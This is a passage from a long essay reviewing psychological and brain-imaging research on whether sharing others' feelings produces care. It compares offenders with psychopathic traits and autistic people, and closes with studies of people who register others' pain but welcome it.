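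The men looked at pictures of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and at harmless versions of the same scenes. Before each block of pictures, they read an instruction to imagine that the situations were happening either to them or to someone else. The results went in opposite directions:

| Region | Imagining one's own pain | Imagining someone else's pain |
|---|---|---|
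| Anterior insula | Stronger in high scorers, on the right | Weaker in high scorers, on both sides |
| Midcingulate cortex | Stronger in high scorers, on both sides | Weaker in high scorers, on the right |
| Right amygdala | All groups responded, with no clear link to either factor | Weaker in men with higher Factor 1 scores |

Decety and colleagues had expected the high scorers to respond less than the low scorers, even to their own imagined pain, and called the stronger response surprising. Their abstract describes the high scorers' response to their own pain as "typical", but *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* (van Dongen, 2020) calls it "atypical". In the data, the high scorers used the usual network and used parts of it more than the low scorers did.

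The correlation between Factor 1 scores and the insula's response to someone else's pain was modest, at −0.27, so differences in those traits account for about 7 percent of the variation in the response. Researchers could infer very little about how callous one man is from a scan of his insula.

In the scanner, these men responded strongly to imagining their own pain, which is a problem for Millidge's suggestion that people with psychopathy attach value poorly even to their own situations. But insula activity doesn't show how bad the imagined injury seemed to them or whether they would learn to avoid it. Van Dongen reports that people with psychopathy are worse than others at learning to associate a signal with something unpleasant, which is closer to what Millidge predicts.

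Decety's result also conflicts with Meffert's. Decety's participants had instructions too, but being told to imagine someone else in pain didn't close the gap. The wording may explain this. Meffert and colleagues asked their participants to feel what the person in the film felt, while Decety and colleagues asked theirs only to imagine the accident happening to someone else, which they could do without feeling anything. An offender in Groningen could have followed Meffert's instruction by imagining the slap on his own hand, which Decety's results suggest such men can do very well. If that is what happened, the two experiments agree that people with psychopathy can respond to their own imagined pain and can apply that response to another person when asked, but that thinking about another person's pain doesn't produce it by itself.

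Both experiments depend on the participants doing what they were told. Decety and colleagues interviewed the men afterwards to check, but their answers may be unreliable, since deceitfulness is one of the traits that raises a PCL-R score. If the high scorers were interested in the blocks about themselves but paid little attention to those about other people, the scans would look much the same.

### What the instruction changes

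One reading of Meffert's result is that people with psychopathy can share others' feelings but rarely do so spontaneously. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, point out that most earlier experiments showed people unpleasant pictures and recorded their responses. Such experiments can show that people with psychopathy don't respond normally, but not that they are unable to. Shane and Groat therefore also asked offenders to try to increase or decrease their emotional response to the pictures. The paper's subtitle, "all you have to do is ask", summarises their conclusion.

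On this reading, therapists might be able to help patients use a capacity they already have instead of building one from nothing, as University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) points out. Anyone who thinks that sharing is enough to produce care can also use this reading to defend their view, by saying that people with psychopathy don't care because they rarely share, and that they would care if they shared as often as other people do.

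The other reading is that the activation has little to do with care. An offender might represent someone else's feelings in his own brain because a researcher has asked him to, yet be no more inclined to help that person, just as an actor can summon fear for a scene without wanting to flee. Meffert's group suggests that a capacity for empathy that usually stays idle could make someone both callous towards victims and good at charming them. They add that nobody has shown that people with psychopathy turn their empathy on and off to suit themselves.

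The scans don't show which of these readings is right because neither Meffert nor Decety gave participants a chance to help. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral dilemmas, leaves open whether thinking deliberately about others' emotions changes the decisions of people with psychopathy, and in which direction. Researchers could easily combine the methods by asking offenders to feel what a stranger feels, checking the scanner for a response, and then letting them squeeze to spare the stranger shocks, as Massaccesi's participants did. If sharing a stranger's feelings is enough to produce care, the offenders should squeeze harder when they share those feelings more.

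Even the weaker response during ordinary viewing is ambiguous, because it could be a result of the offenders' lack of care rather than its cause. Most people pay attention to someone in pain partly because they care what happens to that person. Someone who doesn't care has less reason to look closely or to think about what the other person is feeling. Shane and Groat mention lower motivation as one possible reason for weak emotional responses in psychopathy. If that is the reason here, callousness would explain why the offenders don't share others' feelings, and Meffert's first result would not be evidence about where care comes from.

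Theories of psychopathy also disagree about the cause. One family of theories, described by van Dongen, attributes it to a problem with attention. On this view, people with psychopathy struggle to notice information unrelated to their current goal, whether or not it concerns other people. This fits the finding that their fear responses vary with where their attention is. An instruction to empathise would then work by making the other person's feelings part of the goal.

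Other theories attribute psychopathy to a failure of emotional learning. In the violence inhibition model, a child who hits another child finds the victim's distress unpleasant, comes to associate that unpleasantness with hitting, and learns not to hit. According to the model, faulty circuits in the amygdala and the lower part of the frontal lobe disrupt this learning in people with psychopathy. The model treats another's distress as a punishment, much as Byrnes's Sympathy Reward does, but it better explains why people refrain from harm than why they go out of their way to help.

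### Dots on a wall

An experiment by Drayton and colleagues (2018), described by Chang and colleagues, bears on the attention theories because it involves no pain or emotion. Prisoners looked at pictures of a cartoon avatar standing in a room with dots on the walls. The prisoners could see every dot, but the avatar could see only the ones in front of it. On some trials the researchers asked how many dots the avatar could see, and on others how many the prisoner could see.

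If two dots are in front of the avatar and one is behind it, the participant sees three dots but the avatar sees only two. When asked for their own count, most people take longer to answer "three" than they would if the avatar could also see all three. The avatar's view is irrelevant, but it seems to slow them down. The delay therefore measures how readily people take another's perspective without being asked.

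Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were about as good as other prisoners at counting the dots the avatar could see. But when they counted the dots they could see themselves, the avatar's view slowed them down less. This matches Meffert's pattern of normal performance on request and a weaker spontaneous response. Since dots aren't upsetting, the result also suggests that the weaker spontaneous response isn't specific to other people's suffering.

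Chang and colleagues conclude that people with psychopathy don't automatically take account of what others are thinking, but reaction times can't establish that. An avatar facing a wall draws the eye towards that wall, just as an arrow would, so a smaller delay may only show that the prisoner was good at ignoring distractions.

### How well people with psychopathy read minds

Chang and colleagues report that adults with psychopathy do as well as others on tests of what someone knows or believes. In one such test, a character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the participant has to work out where the second character will look for it. Fictional psychopaths, like Hannibal Lecter, are often much better at reading people than the research suggests real ones are.

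Results for feelings are mixed. People with psychopathy usually do well on simple cartoons, but some have trouble with harder questions. In one study that Chang and colleagues review, adults with psychopathy could tell that a character loved something but had difficulty judging whether one character loved the same thing as another. In a second study, adolescents with callous traits were worse at judging the characters' feelings in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. This might reflect a real weakness in reading emotions, and might also reflect difficulty keeping track of a complicated scene or following the social life of the film's white, middle-class characters.

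*Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy* compared 11 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 controls on tasks with faces and emotions. The prisoners showed no overall deficit in performance, but their amygdala was less active when they worked out what others felt. They may have reached the answers in a different way. With only 11 prisoners, the study could also have missed a real deficit.

Chang and colleagues report that antisocial people without the callous, charming traits of psychopathy also do well on most of these tests. Their difficulties seem more specific. In one study, they recognised when a character had committed a faux pas but struggled to say how the people involved felt afterwards. Poor understanding of other minds therefore doesn't look like a general cause of antisocial behaviour, and these results give no evidence that exceptional understanding is one either.

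Psychologists often group psychopathy with two other personality traits associated with manipulation, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical and calculating attitude towards others), under the name "dark triad". Van Dongen describes an online survey in which people with more of these traits were no better or worse at empathising when tested, but were much less disposed to do it. One survey isn't conclusive, but this one doesn't support the idea that manipulators are especially good at empathising.

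Swindlers may not need unusual insight into other people. Most people know which remark would hurt a friend and could probably talk a lonely relative into lending them money, but they don't want to. A swindler with average insight and no such reluctance already has a large advantage. Swindlers can also choose their victims, take their time and concentrate on a clear goal. Chang and colleagues note that people with psychopathy read others best under these conditions, because deceiving someone requires deliberate attention to what that person thinks. Everyday friendship depends more on noticing things without being prompted.

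Psychopathy is good evidence that cognitive empathy alone doesn't produce care, because people with psychopathy can understand others about as well as most people do, at least in simple situations, and still treat them badly. The evidence on affect sharing is much less clear, since scans of offenders have given conflicting results on whether it is weaker in psychopathy.

### Stronger responses to violence

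In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, Nummenmaa, Lukkarinen and colleagues (2021) showed clips from Hollywood films to 19 men in a Finnish prison who had committed murder, manslaughter, attempted manslaughter or grievous bodily harm, and to 19 men of similar age with no such record. They told the men only to watch as they would at the cinema or at home, which is almost the same as Meffert's first instruction. During violent scenes, the offenders responded more strongly than the controls in the insula, the cingulate cortex and several other regions. If people with psychopathy share less when nobody asks them to, the offenders should have responded more weakly.

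The prisoners' average PCL-R score was 26.5, so many of them would not have counted as psychopathic in an American study. They may also have watched the scenes differently, because a film fight is exciting and has a winner, and a violent man may identify with the attacker. The insula and cingulate respond to so many things that their activity could come from excitement as easily as from the victim's pain. Meffert's close-ups of hands were much less dramatic.

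Another explanation is that callousness and impulsiveness have opposite effects. Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues analyzed brain scans of 46 ordinary men looking at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations (*Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits*, 2015). Men with more callous and manipulative traits responded less in the insula and midcingulate cortex than other equally impulsive men. Those with more impulsive and antisocial traits responded more than other equally callous men.

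Such effects can hide each other, because callous people tend to be impulsive as well. The correlation between the two sets of traits in this sample was 0.66. Suppose, for illustration, that the brain's response is:

response = impulsiveness − callousness

Both traits are measured in standard deviations from the average. A man two standard deviations above average on both has a response of 0, the same as a man who is average on both, so a researcher who compared them by total psychopathy score would find no difference. Looking at callousness alone would still miss about two-thirds of its effect. Men who are one standard deviation more callous are also, on average, 0.66 standard deviations more impulsive, so their response is lower by only 1 − 0.66, or 0.34.

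This could explain why one group of offenders responds weakly and another strongly, since the mix of callous and impulsive people varies between prisons. Nummenmaa and colleagues found something similar among 100 volunteers from the general population, in whom impulsive traits had the clearest link with strong responses to violence. But callous traits also went with stronger responses in some frontal areas, which the explanation doesn't predict. It also doesn't explain why, when Decety's prisoners imagined someone else in pain, the insula response was weaker in men who scored higher on either factor.

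In an interview about a separate study of prisoners, *Brain Response to Empathy-Eliciting Scenarios Involving Pain in Incarcerated Individuals With Psychopathy*, Decety says that those with psychopathy surprisingly showed more activity than controls in the insula when they saw others in pain. They showed less activity in the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, areas low in the front of the brain that help people judge what things are worth to them.

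Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, cite a meta-analysis with a similar result. Across a range of tasks, psychopathy was associated with more activity in and around the insula and less in the amygdala. Yoder and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathy do process another person's pain, but that the signal doesn't influence what they learn about the outcomes of events.

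This is the best case in the offender research for treating sharing as one ingredient of care. The other person's pain would be registered in the brain but given no weight, like the stranger's shocks multiplied by zero. (It might even be given positive value, as a later section discusses.) But the argument infers shared pain from activity in the insula, and a failure to value that pain from low activity in the prefrontal cortex. Both inferences are shaky, because the location of brain activity doesn't establish which mental process is taking place.

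Decety's 2013 data show how difficult such inferences are. When high scorers imagined their own pain, activity in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex rose and fell together. When they imagined someone else's, activity in one region tended to rise as it fell in the other. Low scorers showed the reverse pattern, with activity in the two regions moving in opposite directions when they imagined their own pain. If the high scorers' pattern meant that they care only about their own pain, it would absurdly follow that low scorers care about other people's pain and not their own.

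Yoder and colleagues then gave almost the same task to 109 women in prison, 27 of whom scored 30 or more. They found no brain region where the response was related to PCL-R scores, although connections between some regions did vary with the scores. Decety's findings could still be right. Decety and colleagues looked for group differences in regions they had picked in advance, which makes small effects easier to find than a search of the whole brain does, and psychopathy may also work differently in women. But a robust difference in how people with psychopathy respond to pain should have shown up in this study.

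### Small samples and a broad diagnosis

Such conflicts are common across the field. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues, 2020) covers 118 studies and describes their results as heterogeneous, with no consensus. Studies disagree even about the size of the amygdala. Most that reported a difference found it smaller in people with psychopathy, but one found it larger.

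Many studies are tiny, which is part of the trouble. With 19 people in each group, the difference between their averages has to reach about two-thirds of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Researchers will miss most smaller differences and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. Nummenmaa and colleagues reply that offenders with psychopathy differ so much from other people that small groups can still be informative. That is reasonable if the difference in the brain is as large as the difference in behaviour, but Decety's correlations suggest that it isn't. Nummenmaa and colleagues also scanned a further 100 volunteers, which is a better answer to the problem of small groups.

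The way reviewers count results can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The main tables in Johanson's review list brain regions where researchers found an association with psychopathy. If ten teams study the insula and four find a difference, such a table lists those four results and omits the other six. A reader may conclude that the insula is abnormal in psychopathy even though most of the studies found no difference. Johanson and colleagues do mention some null and contradictory results in the text, but only a count of every test of a region, whatever the outcome, would show how reliable the differences are. Meta-analyses have the same problem if they rely on the locations that researchers chose to report.

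Critics can also question whether the diagnosis picks out a single condition. The PCL-R has 20 items, including shallow emotion, lack of remorse and lack of empathy. Someone who scored 0 on those three could still score up to 34 on the other 17 and count as psychopathic. Several items refer directly to criminal activity, so a high score partly reflects what a person has done. Van Dongen argues that people with the same diagnosis can differ widely in impulsiveness, empathy and anxiety, and that researchers should instead group them by how their minds and brains work.

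In practice, few people with high scores are likely to be warm and remorseful. Among the women in Yoder's study, those who scored 30 or more averaged 13.3 on Factor 1, compared with 8.9 for the whole sample. The diagnosis therefore tends to select callous people, although it also depends on much besides callousness. Researchers can also analyse the two factors separately, as Seara-Cardoso and colleagues did, or treat the traits as dimensions along which everyone varies.

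Scoring callousness separately still doesn't measure care. Assessors infer callousness from an interview and a criminal record, and some of the people they assess are practised liars. A prisoner's file contains a lot about the harm he has done to other people and almost nothing about what he would give up to help them.

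## Callous traits and autism compared

The research on psychopathy suggests that people can understand others fairly well without caring about them. Many psychologists think that autism often shows the opposite pattern, in which someone finds other people's minds hard to read but still cares about those people. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and usually involves focused interests, repetitive behaviour or unusual responses to sensations. Autistic people vary widely, so any comparison between groups is about averages.

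Together, the two cases would make a double dissociation. If callous children passed a test of understanding but failed a test of concern, that result alone could mean either that the two capacities are separate or that the test of concern is harder. If autistic children showed the reverse pattern, a difference in difficulty couldn't explain both results.

*The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a review of 36 studies, describes the usual claim that autistic people struggle with cognitive empathy but not affective empathy, while people with psychopathy show the reverse. This claim is about sharing feelings, which is different from caring, though many of the studies don't distinguish between them.

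### Four groups of boys

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) made the first direct comparison in *Feeling, caring, knowing*. They tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning their teachers rated them high on both conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion). Another 23 had conduct problems without the callous traits, 21 were autistic, and 31 comparison boys scored low on both ratings.

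Two tasks measured understanding. In the first, a boy in a story hides some chocolate in his bag while a girl secretly watches him through a window. Participants had to work out where the boy would expect her to look. In the second, they watched cartoons of two triangles, in which one might trick the other, and described what happened. They scored higher if they described the triangles as acting on intentions.

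The other tasks were about feelings and concern. The boys rated how afraid or guilty they would feel in various situations, such as after making a quiet girl cry. They also imagined being aggressive towards another boy and rated how much they would care about the results, including making him feel bad.

| Average score | Psychopathic tendencies | Conduct problems only | Comparison | Autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
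| Chocolate story (maximum 14) | 14.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Triangles, use of intentions (maximum 20) | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Own fear (maximum 4) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Own guilt (maximum 4) | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Callous traits, rated by teachers (maximum 72) | 41.7 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about making a victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. Autistic boys answered much like the comparison boys. Boys with conduct problems alone didn't differ from the comparison group on any task, so bad behaviour in general doesn't seem to explain the lower concern for victims, although the boys with psychopathic tendencies also behaved worse than the boys with conduct problems alone.

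The gap in concern for the victim appeared only in stories where the aggressor wanted something, such as an object the victim had. When the victim had provoked the aggressor, the groups didn't differ reliably in how much they said they would care about the victim's feelings. Perhaps most boys stop caring about someone who has just provoked them.

The evidence that callous boys understand others normally is weaker than it looks. The chocolate story was too easy, since every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks and even the autistic boys averaged 13.2 out of 14. On the harder triangles task, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored about 0.6 of a standard deviation below the comparison boys, which put them slightly closer to the autistic boys. The study was too small to establish whether that gap with the comparison boys was real.

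The evidence on concern has a different weakness, because a boy can easily say he would care about the victim of an imaginary fight even if he wouldn't, and most boys know what adults want to hear. Jones and colleagues suspect that this affected answers to the questions about guilt, where the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

Millidge suggests that callous people respond weakly even to their own bad outcomes. Boys with psychopathic tendencies did expect to feel less fear than the comparison boys, and they cared less about being punished for hitting back. But they expected to feel about as much disgust and embarrassment as the other boys, so not all of their reactions to their own situations were weaker.

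### Traits in the general population

In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013) looked for the same pattern in 110 healthy adults. The participants filled in questionnaires about their psychopathic and autistic traits and described triangle cartoons like those Jones used. They also looked at sad, frightened, angry and happy faces and rated their own feelings on a scale of cartoon figures that ranged from smiling to frowning.

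People with more psychopathic traits reported weaker responses to the faces (a correlation of −0.26) but did about as well as others with the triangles (−0.05). People with more autistic traits did slightly worse with the triangles (−0.21) and reported only slightly weaker responses to the faces (−0.10, which could be chance).

This apparent double dissociation could be due to chance. One correlation can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is small. With 110 people, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for the faces about one time in six, and the same is true for the triangles. The scores on the two tasks also correlated with each other at 0.40, more strongly than either did with any of the traits.

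The faces task measures, at best, whether people feel what others feel, and someone can frown at a sad face without wanting to help. In *Feeling, Caring, Knowing Revisited*, Brazil, Kurganov and colleagues (2024) therefore gave 884 students questionnaires that measured knowing, feeling and caring separately. With the other two held constant, psychopathic traits were associated with less caring and autistic traits with less knowing. Neither was independently associated with feeling what others feel.

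That doesn't show that callous people share others' feelings without caring about them. If sharing produced concern, and a lack of concern made people callous, then holding concern constant would hide the effect of sharing. The questionnaires also overlap, because measuring callousness requires asking whether someone cares about others. In another study, which PsyPost describes, the three kinds of empathy together accounted for 58 percent of the variation in callousness but only 8 percent of the variation in antisocial behaviour. Some of that 58 percent probably comes from the overlap between the questionnaires.

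### Faces, laughter and crying

Brain scans avoid the problem of overlapping questions. In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, Sun, Lukkarinen and colleagues (2022) scanned 19 male offenders with high psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and 19 controls. The men watched short videos of neutral faces turning happy, angry or disgusted, and listened to recordings of laughter and crying. The groups differed mainly in brain areas that handle movement and touch. These areas also respond when people see others' expressions, as if the brain were partly acting them out.

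In these areas, the offenders responded more weakly than the controls to all three expressions and to laughter, while the autistic men responded more weakly only to disgusted faces and laughter. The autistic men responded more strongly than the controls to angry faces in two areas towards the back of the brain. When Sun and colleagues compared the offenders with the autistic men directly, the offenders responded less to every expression.

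These results support one part of the simple contrast, because the offenders mirrored other people's expressions less than the autistic men did. They don't show that autistic men mirror normally, and the researchers did not test understanding or concern. The insula and amygdala, which feature in most theories of callousness, did not differ between the groups.

The groups also did not differ in their responses to crying, the only clear sign of suffering in the experiment. But this is a poor test of whether the offenders respond to distress, because even in the controls, crying mostly activated areas involved in hearing. If the controls respond little elsewhere in the brain, a weaker response in the offenders will be hard to detect.

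The offenders also differed from the other men in ways unrelated to callousness. Almost all had used illegal drugs, and most had no more than a primary education. The study had no comparison group of prisoners without psychopathic traits. The offenders match those in Nummenmaa's film experiment in number, convictions and average PCL-R score, so they are probably the same men. If so, the same men responded weakly to a stranger's face but more strongly than controls to violence in films, which would be hard to explain by a general inability to respond to other people.

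### Alexithymia

Many autistic people also have alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues reported that empathic responses in the insula varied with people's level of alexithymia and not with whether they were autistic. On this view, people with alexithymia share others' feelings less, whether or not they are autistic, and autistic people without it share them as much as anyone else does.

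A plausible reason is that people use their own inner states as clues to what others feel, as in theories that Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*. A man who can't tell whether the tightness in his stomach is fear or hunger would then be less able to use it to recognize that someone else is frightened.

Another experiment fits the idea that people use their own reactions to represent other people's. In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, 34 autistic people and 33 non-autistic people read descriptions of emotional situations and imagined them happening to themselves, a friend or a stranger. The autistic group scored lower on both understanding and sharing other people's emotions. They also reacted less strongly when they imagined the situations happening to themselves,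 which statistically accounted for at least part of both differences.

Other studies have found a smaller role for alexithymia. One scanning study found that it made no difference to empathy for pain in autism, but Lockwood and colleagues point out that its participants' alexithymia scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 3.8, compared with 11.8 in Bird's study. With so little variation, the study could have missed an effect of alexithymia.

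In *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia*, Shah, Livingston and colleagues (2019) found that people with more autistic traits had lower empathy, even after allowing for alexithymia. They surveyed more than 600 adults from the general population, according to The Conversation's *Autism is linked to lower levels of empathy*.

The results from Lockwood's 110 adults suggest that both sides could be partly right. Alexithymia may reduce affect sharing, but it didn't explain why people with more autistic traits had difficulty with mindreading. People with more alexithymia reported weaker responses to the faces, even after allowing for psychopathic and autistic traits, although this result was only just statistically significant. People with more autistic traits did worse with the triangles, and the size of that link hardly changed when Lockwood and colleagues took alexithymia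 into account, although it then fell just short of statistical significance.

Alexithymia also statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathic traits and low empathy in Burghart and colleagues' surveys of 315 members of the public and 50 patients in a German forensic hospital. Their empathy score combines perspective taking, concern and absorption in fiction, so it can't show which of these alexithymia affects. If alexithymia does reduce the sharing of others' feelings in many people who aren't callous, a lack of such sharing can't be enough to make someone callous.

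### Reviews and raters

Reviews that combine many of these small studies should help, but the reviews of autism disagree. According to Psychology Today's *The Autism and Empathy Myth*, a meta-analysis of 226 studies with more than 57,000 participants found that autistic people had more difficulty with cognitive empathy than others did. The difference in affect sharing was smaller, and it was not statistically significant in the highest-quality studies. Questionnaires that produce a single empathy score exaggerated the difference because they include questions about social skills.

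Song, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective*, analysed 51 studies with 2,095 autistic people. They found less cognitive empathy and less concern, but intact accuracy in judging what another person was feeling at the time. The last two findings don't fit the simple contrast, under which autistic people should have normal concern and impaired accuracy.

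Such conflicts arise partly because researchers measure different things. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) notes that some studies of emotional empathy in autism measure only concern, others only personal distress, and others a combination of the two. An autistic woman who finds a friend's crying unbearable and has to leave the room would look very empathetic on a measure of distress, but someone who recorded only whether she stayed to help might call her cold.

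In *Empathy and Autism*, 239 autistic people and 690 others rated their own empathy. The autistic group scored about one standard deviation lower on cognitive empathy and on sharing positive emotions, but only half a standard deviation lower on sharing negative ones. Affect sharing also varied more among autistic people. Some may share other people's feelings intensely and some hardly at all, so it makes little sense to ask whether autistic people as a group share less.

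Whether people with psychopathy appear to understand others normally depends heavily on the method. Burghart and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found both cognitive and affective empathy reduced, affective empathy only slightly more. But in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners' psychopathy scores on the PCL-R barely correlated (0.09) with their performance on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test.

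Callous children tend to look worse at understanding others' feelings when other people rate them. Georgiou, Shalev and colleagues (2026), in *Empathic Disequilibrium in Autistic Traits and CU Traits*, asked parents in Cyprus to rate 163 children aged 4 to 10. Callous traits correlated at −0.46 with understanding others' feelings and only −0.23 with sharing them, the opposite of what the usual claim predicts. But the same parent filled in every questionnaire, and a parent who sees a child hurt others without remorse may assume that the child doesn't understand. Critics also argue that the scale for understanding partly measures callousness.

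Chang and colleagues report a similar pattern across questionnaire studies of young people. The link between callous traits and poor understanding is strongest when parents or teachers rate them, and small or absent when the young people rate themselves. Neither source is ideal. Callous teenagers, for example, may overrate their own insight.

In Georgiou's sample, callous and autistic traits correlated at 0.60, so parents didn't see them as opposites. Some children have both. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier study in which autistic children with psychopathic tendencies had difficulty with both understanding and affective empathy, while other autistic children had difficulty only with understanding.

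Adults can mistake autism for callousness. In Jones's study, teachers rated the autistic boys higher on callous traits than the comparison boys, although both groups of boys expressed as much concern for victims. The teachers' inventory covers showing emotion as well as guilt and concern, so a boy who cares but rarely shows it can score as callous.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual. Milton called this the "double empathy problem". Researchers have studied how well autistic people read others much more often than the reverse.

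Autism Answers Back's *The Empathy Deficit Isn't Ours*, an essay by an anonymous autistic blogger, describes missing a social cue and then crying alone hours later over a friend's pain. A researcher who watched only the conversation would miss this reaction, and the friend might never know about it.

The argument also raises doubts about tests of mindreading. In Jones's triangles task, the boys got one score for describing intentions and another for how well their descriptions matched what the designers had in mind. The autistic boys scored lower than the comparison boys for describing intentions, but the groups did not reliably differ in how well their descriptions matched. The autistic boys may have followed the story and described it in different terms.

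If the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, autistic people should understand each other well. In a 2020 experiment, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this by having people pass a story along a chain, as in the game of telephone. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. A larger experiment with 311 people, published in 2025, found no difference between the three kinds of chain.

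The second result counts against the idea that mixed groups communicate worse, at least for this task. It also doesn't support the idea that autistic people communicate poorly. But retelling a story is very different from noticing that someone is upset, so neither experiment settles much about empathy.

Researchers still disagree about the theory. In a 2024 critical analysis, Lucy Livingston and colleagues acknowledged its promise but urged caution. Bollen and van Grunsven replied in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (2025) that autism research urgently needs this alternative because mainstream work in the field contains fallacies and injustices. Such injustices would be a good reason to change how researchers treat autistic people, but they wouldn't show that the theory's predictions are correct.

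If Milton is right that autistic people understand each other well, they aren't examples of care without understanding. Callous people who read others well would still show that understanding can exist without care, but that would be a single dissociation rather than a double one.

### Kennett and McGeer on moral concern

Philosophers have used the comparison to ask what moral concern depends on. Followers of David Hume hold that it grows out of sympathy, the tendency to feel what others feel. Jeanette Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) argues against this view that autistic people have difficulty with empathy yet often care a great deal about doing right by others. People with psychopathy lack this concern, so Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy can't be what makes them amoral. Following Kant, she proposed that moral concern comes from respect for reasons. On her account,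 a moral person sees that someone else's interests are a reason to act, and is moved by that.

Victoria McGeer replied in 2008 that reason alone probably doesn't move autistic people to be moral. She agreed that they can be moral without the usual kind of empathy, but thought that many are driven by a passion for order, which makes rules and fairness matter deeply to them. Their moral concern would then still come from emotion, even if that emotion isn't sympathy. *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality* also defends the view that autistic people's morality rests on emotion, and notes that researchers disagree about whether autistic people lack empathy at all.

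That disagreement weakens Kennett's argument. If many autistic people share others' feelings, their moral concern may come from sympathy, as Hume would expect. But Kennett needs only a few clear cases of people who share very little of others' feelings and still care. The best candidates may be people with severe alexithymia, whether or not they are autistic. A brain scan combined with the squeezing task could test them, as it could test offenders.

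Moral concern is also broader than care. Someone might return a lost wallet because keeping it would break a rule, without thinking much about its owner. If McGeer is right, some of the conduct that impressed Kennett may be motivated by rules in this way, but so is a lot of honest behaviour by people who aren't autistic. And the autistic boys in Jones's study said they would care about the victim's feelings, which goes beyond wanting to obey a rule.

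The comparison is more informative about whether caring about other people requires an accurate model of them. In the questions about feelings and concern, Jones told the boys what the other person felt, with statements such as "you forgot your friend's birthday and made him feel sad." The autistic boys didn't have to work it out, and their answers showed as much concern as the other boys' did. So people can apparently care about someone's feelings without being good at inferring them, though they still have to learn somehow that something is wrong before they can respond.

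Understanding another person accurately matters more for whether help works than for whether someone wants to help. Someone who hugs a distressed autistic friend may act out of care and still make things worse, if the friend dislikes being touched. Understanding the friend better would make the help more effective, but the wish to help was already there. Someone without that wish could use a better understanding of others to do harm. Jones and colleagues warn that teaching boys with psychopathic tendencies to recognise emotions may only make them better at manipulating their victims.

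## People who register another's pain and enjoy it

A cruel person wants the victim's misery itself, whereas a swindler usually wants money and causes misery as a side effect. Suppose a man smashes his brother's guitar to hurt him, and the brother shrugs because he had been meaning to throw it out. The man has failed at what he was trying to do. To aim at his brother's suffering, he had to represent it as suffering.

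According to the argument from cruelty, representing someone's pain doesn't determine whether a person wants to cause it or relieve it, because the same representation can guide either attempt. Strong feelings don't determine this either, since another's pain can excite a cruel person as much as it alarms a kind one.

By itself, though, the argument is only about understanding. The man could know that his brother would be miserable the way he knows the guitar is made of wood, without using any of the mental processes that handle his own misery. To refute the view that sharing someone's pain is enough to produce care, we would need a person who shares the victim's pain and still wants the victim to suffer. Several research groups have scanned the brains of people who might fit that description.

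### Unfair players and rival fans

Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, gave 16 men and 16 women a reason to like one stranger and dislike another. The strangers were actors who played a money game with each participant. In each round, the participant could keep ten points or send them to an actor, who received triple the amount. One actor sent back a generous amount and the other very little. Afterwards, the participant lay in the scanner with an actor on each side, and coloured arrows showed which of the three was about to get a painful shock.

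Both men and women showed a response in the insula when the fair player was in pain. In women, the response to the unfair player's pain was only slightly weaker, but in men it was absent. Men also showed a stronger response to the unfair player's pain than to the fair player's in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, an area important for reward. This response was strongest in the men who said they most wanted revenge.

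Singer and colleagues say the difference between the sexes needs to be confirmed by further experiments. They suggest that the design may have favoured men because the punishment was physical rather than financial or psychological. They also used a lenient statistical threshold in the regions they picked in advance, which makes false positives more likely.

The men's results look like the friend-or-enemy setting in Byrnes's theory, but they aren't an example of someone enjoying a pain that they share, because the sign of reward appeared only as the sign of sharing disappeared. This is consistent with the view that sharing is enough to produce care, since the men had stopped sharing the unfair player's pain. But a short game for small stakes was enough to make them stop, which is awkward for that view because it suggests that sharing depends on what people already think of each other.

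Participants in the experiment had no chance to help. In 2010, *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, by Hein, Silani and colleagues including Singer and Batson, added one. Football fans saw a supporter of their own team or of a rival team in pain, and could then take some of the pain themselves to spare him. The response in the insula and the concern that participants reported best predicted helping a fellow supporter. The response in the nucleus accumbens and a low opinion of the rival best predicted refusing to help him.

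These choices are much better evidence about care than a questionnaire, because helping was painful. They also help interpret the accumbens response, which was associated with leaving someone to suffer. But the response only predicted the choices and may not have influenced them, since disliking the rival could have caused both the response and the refusal to help.

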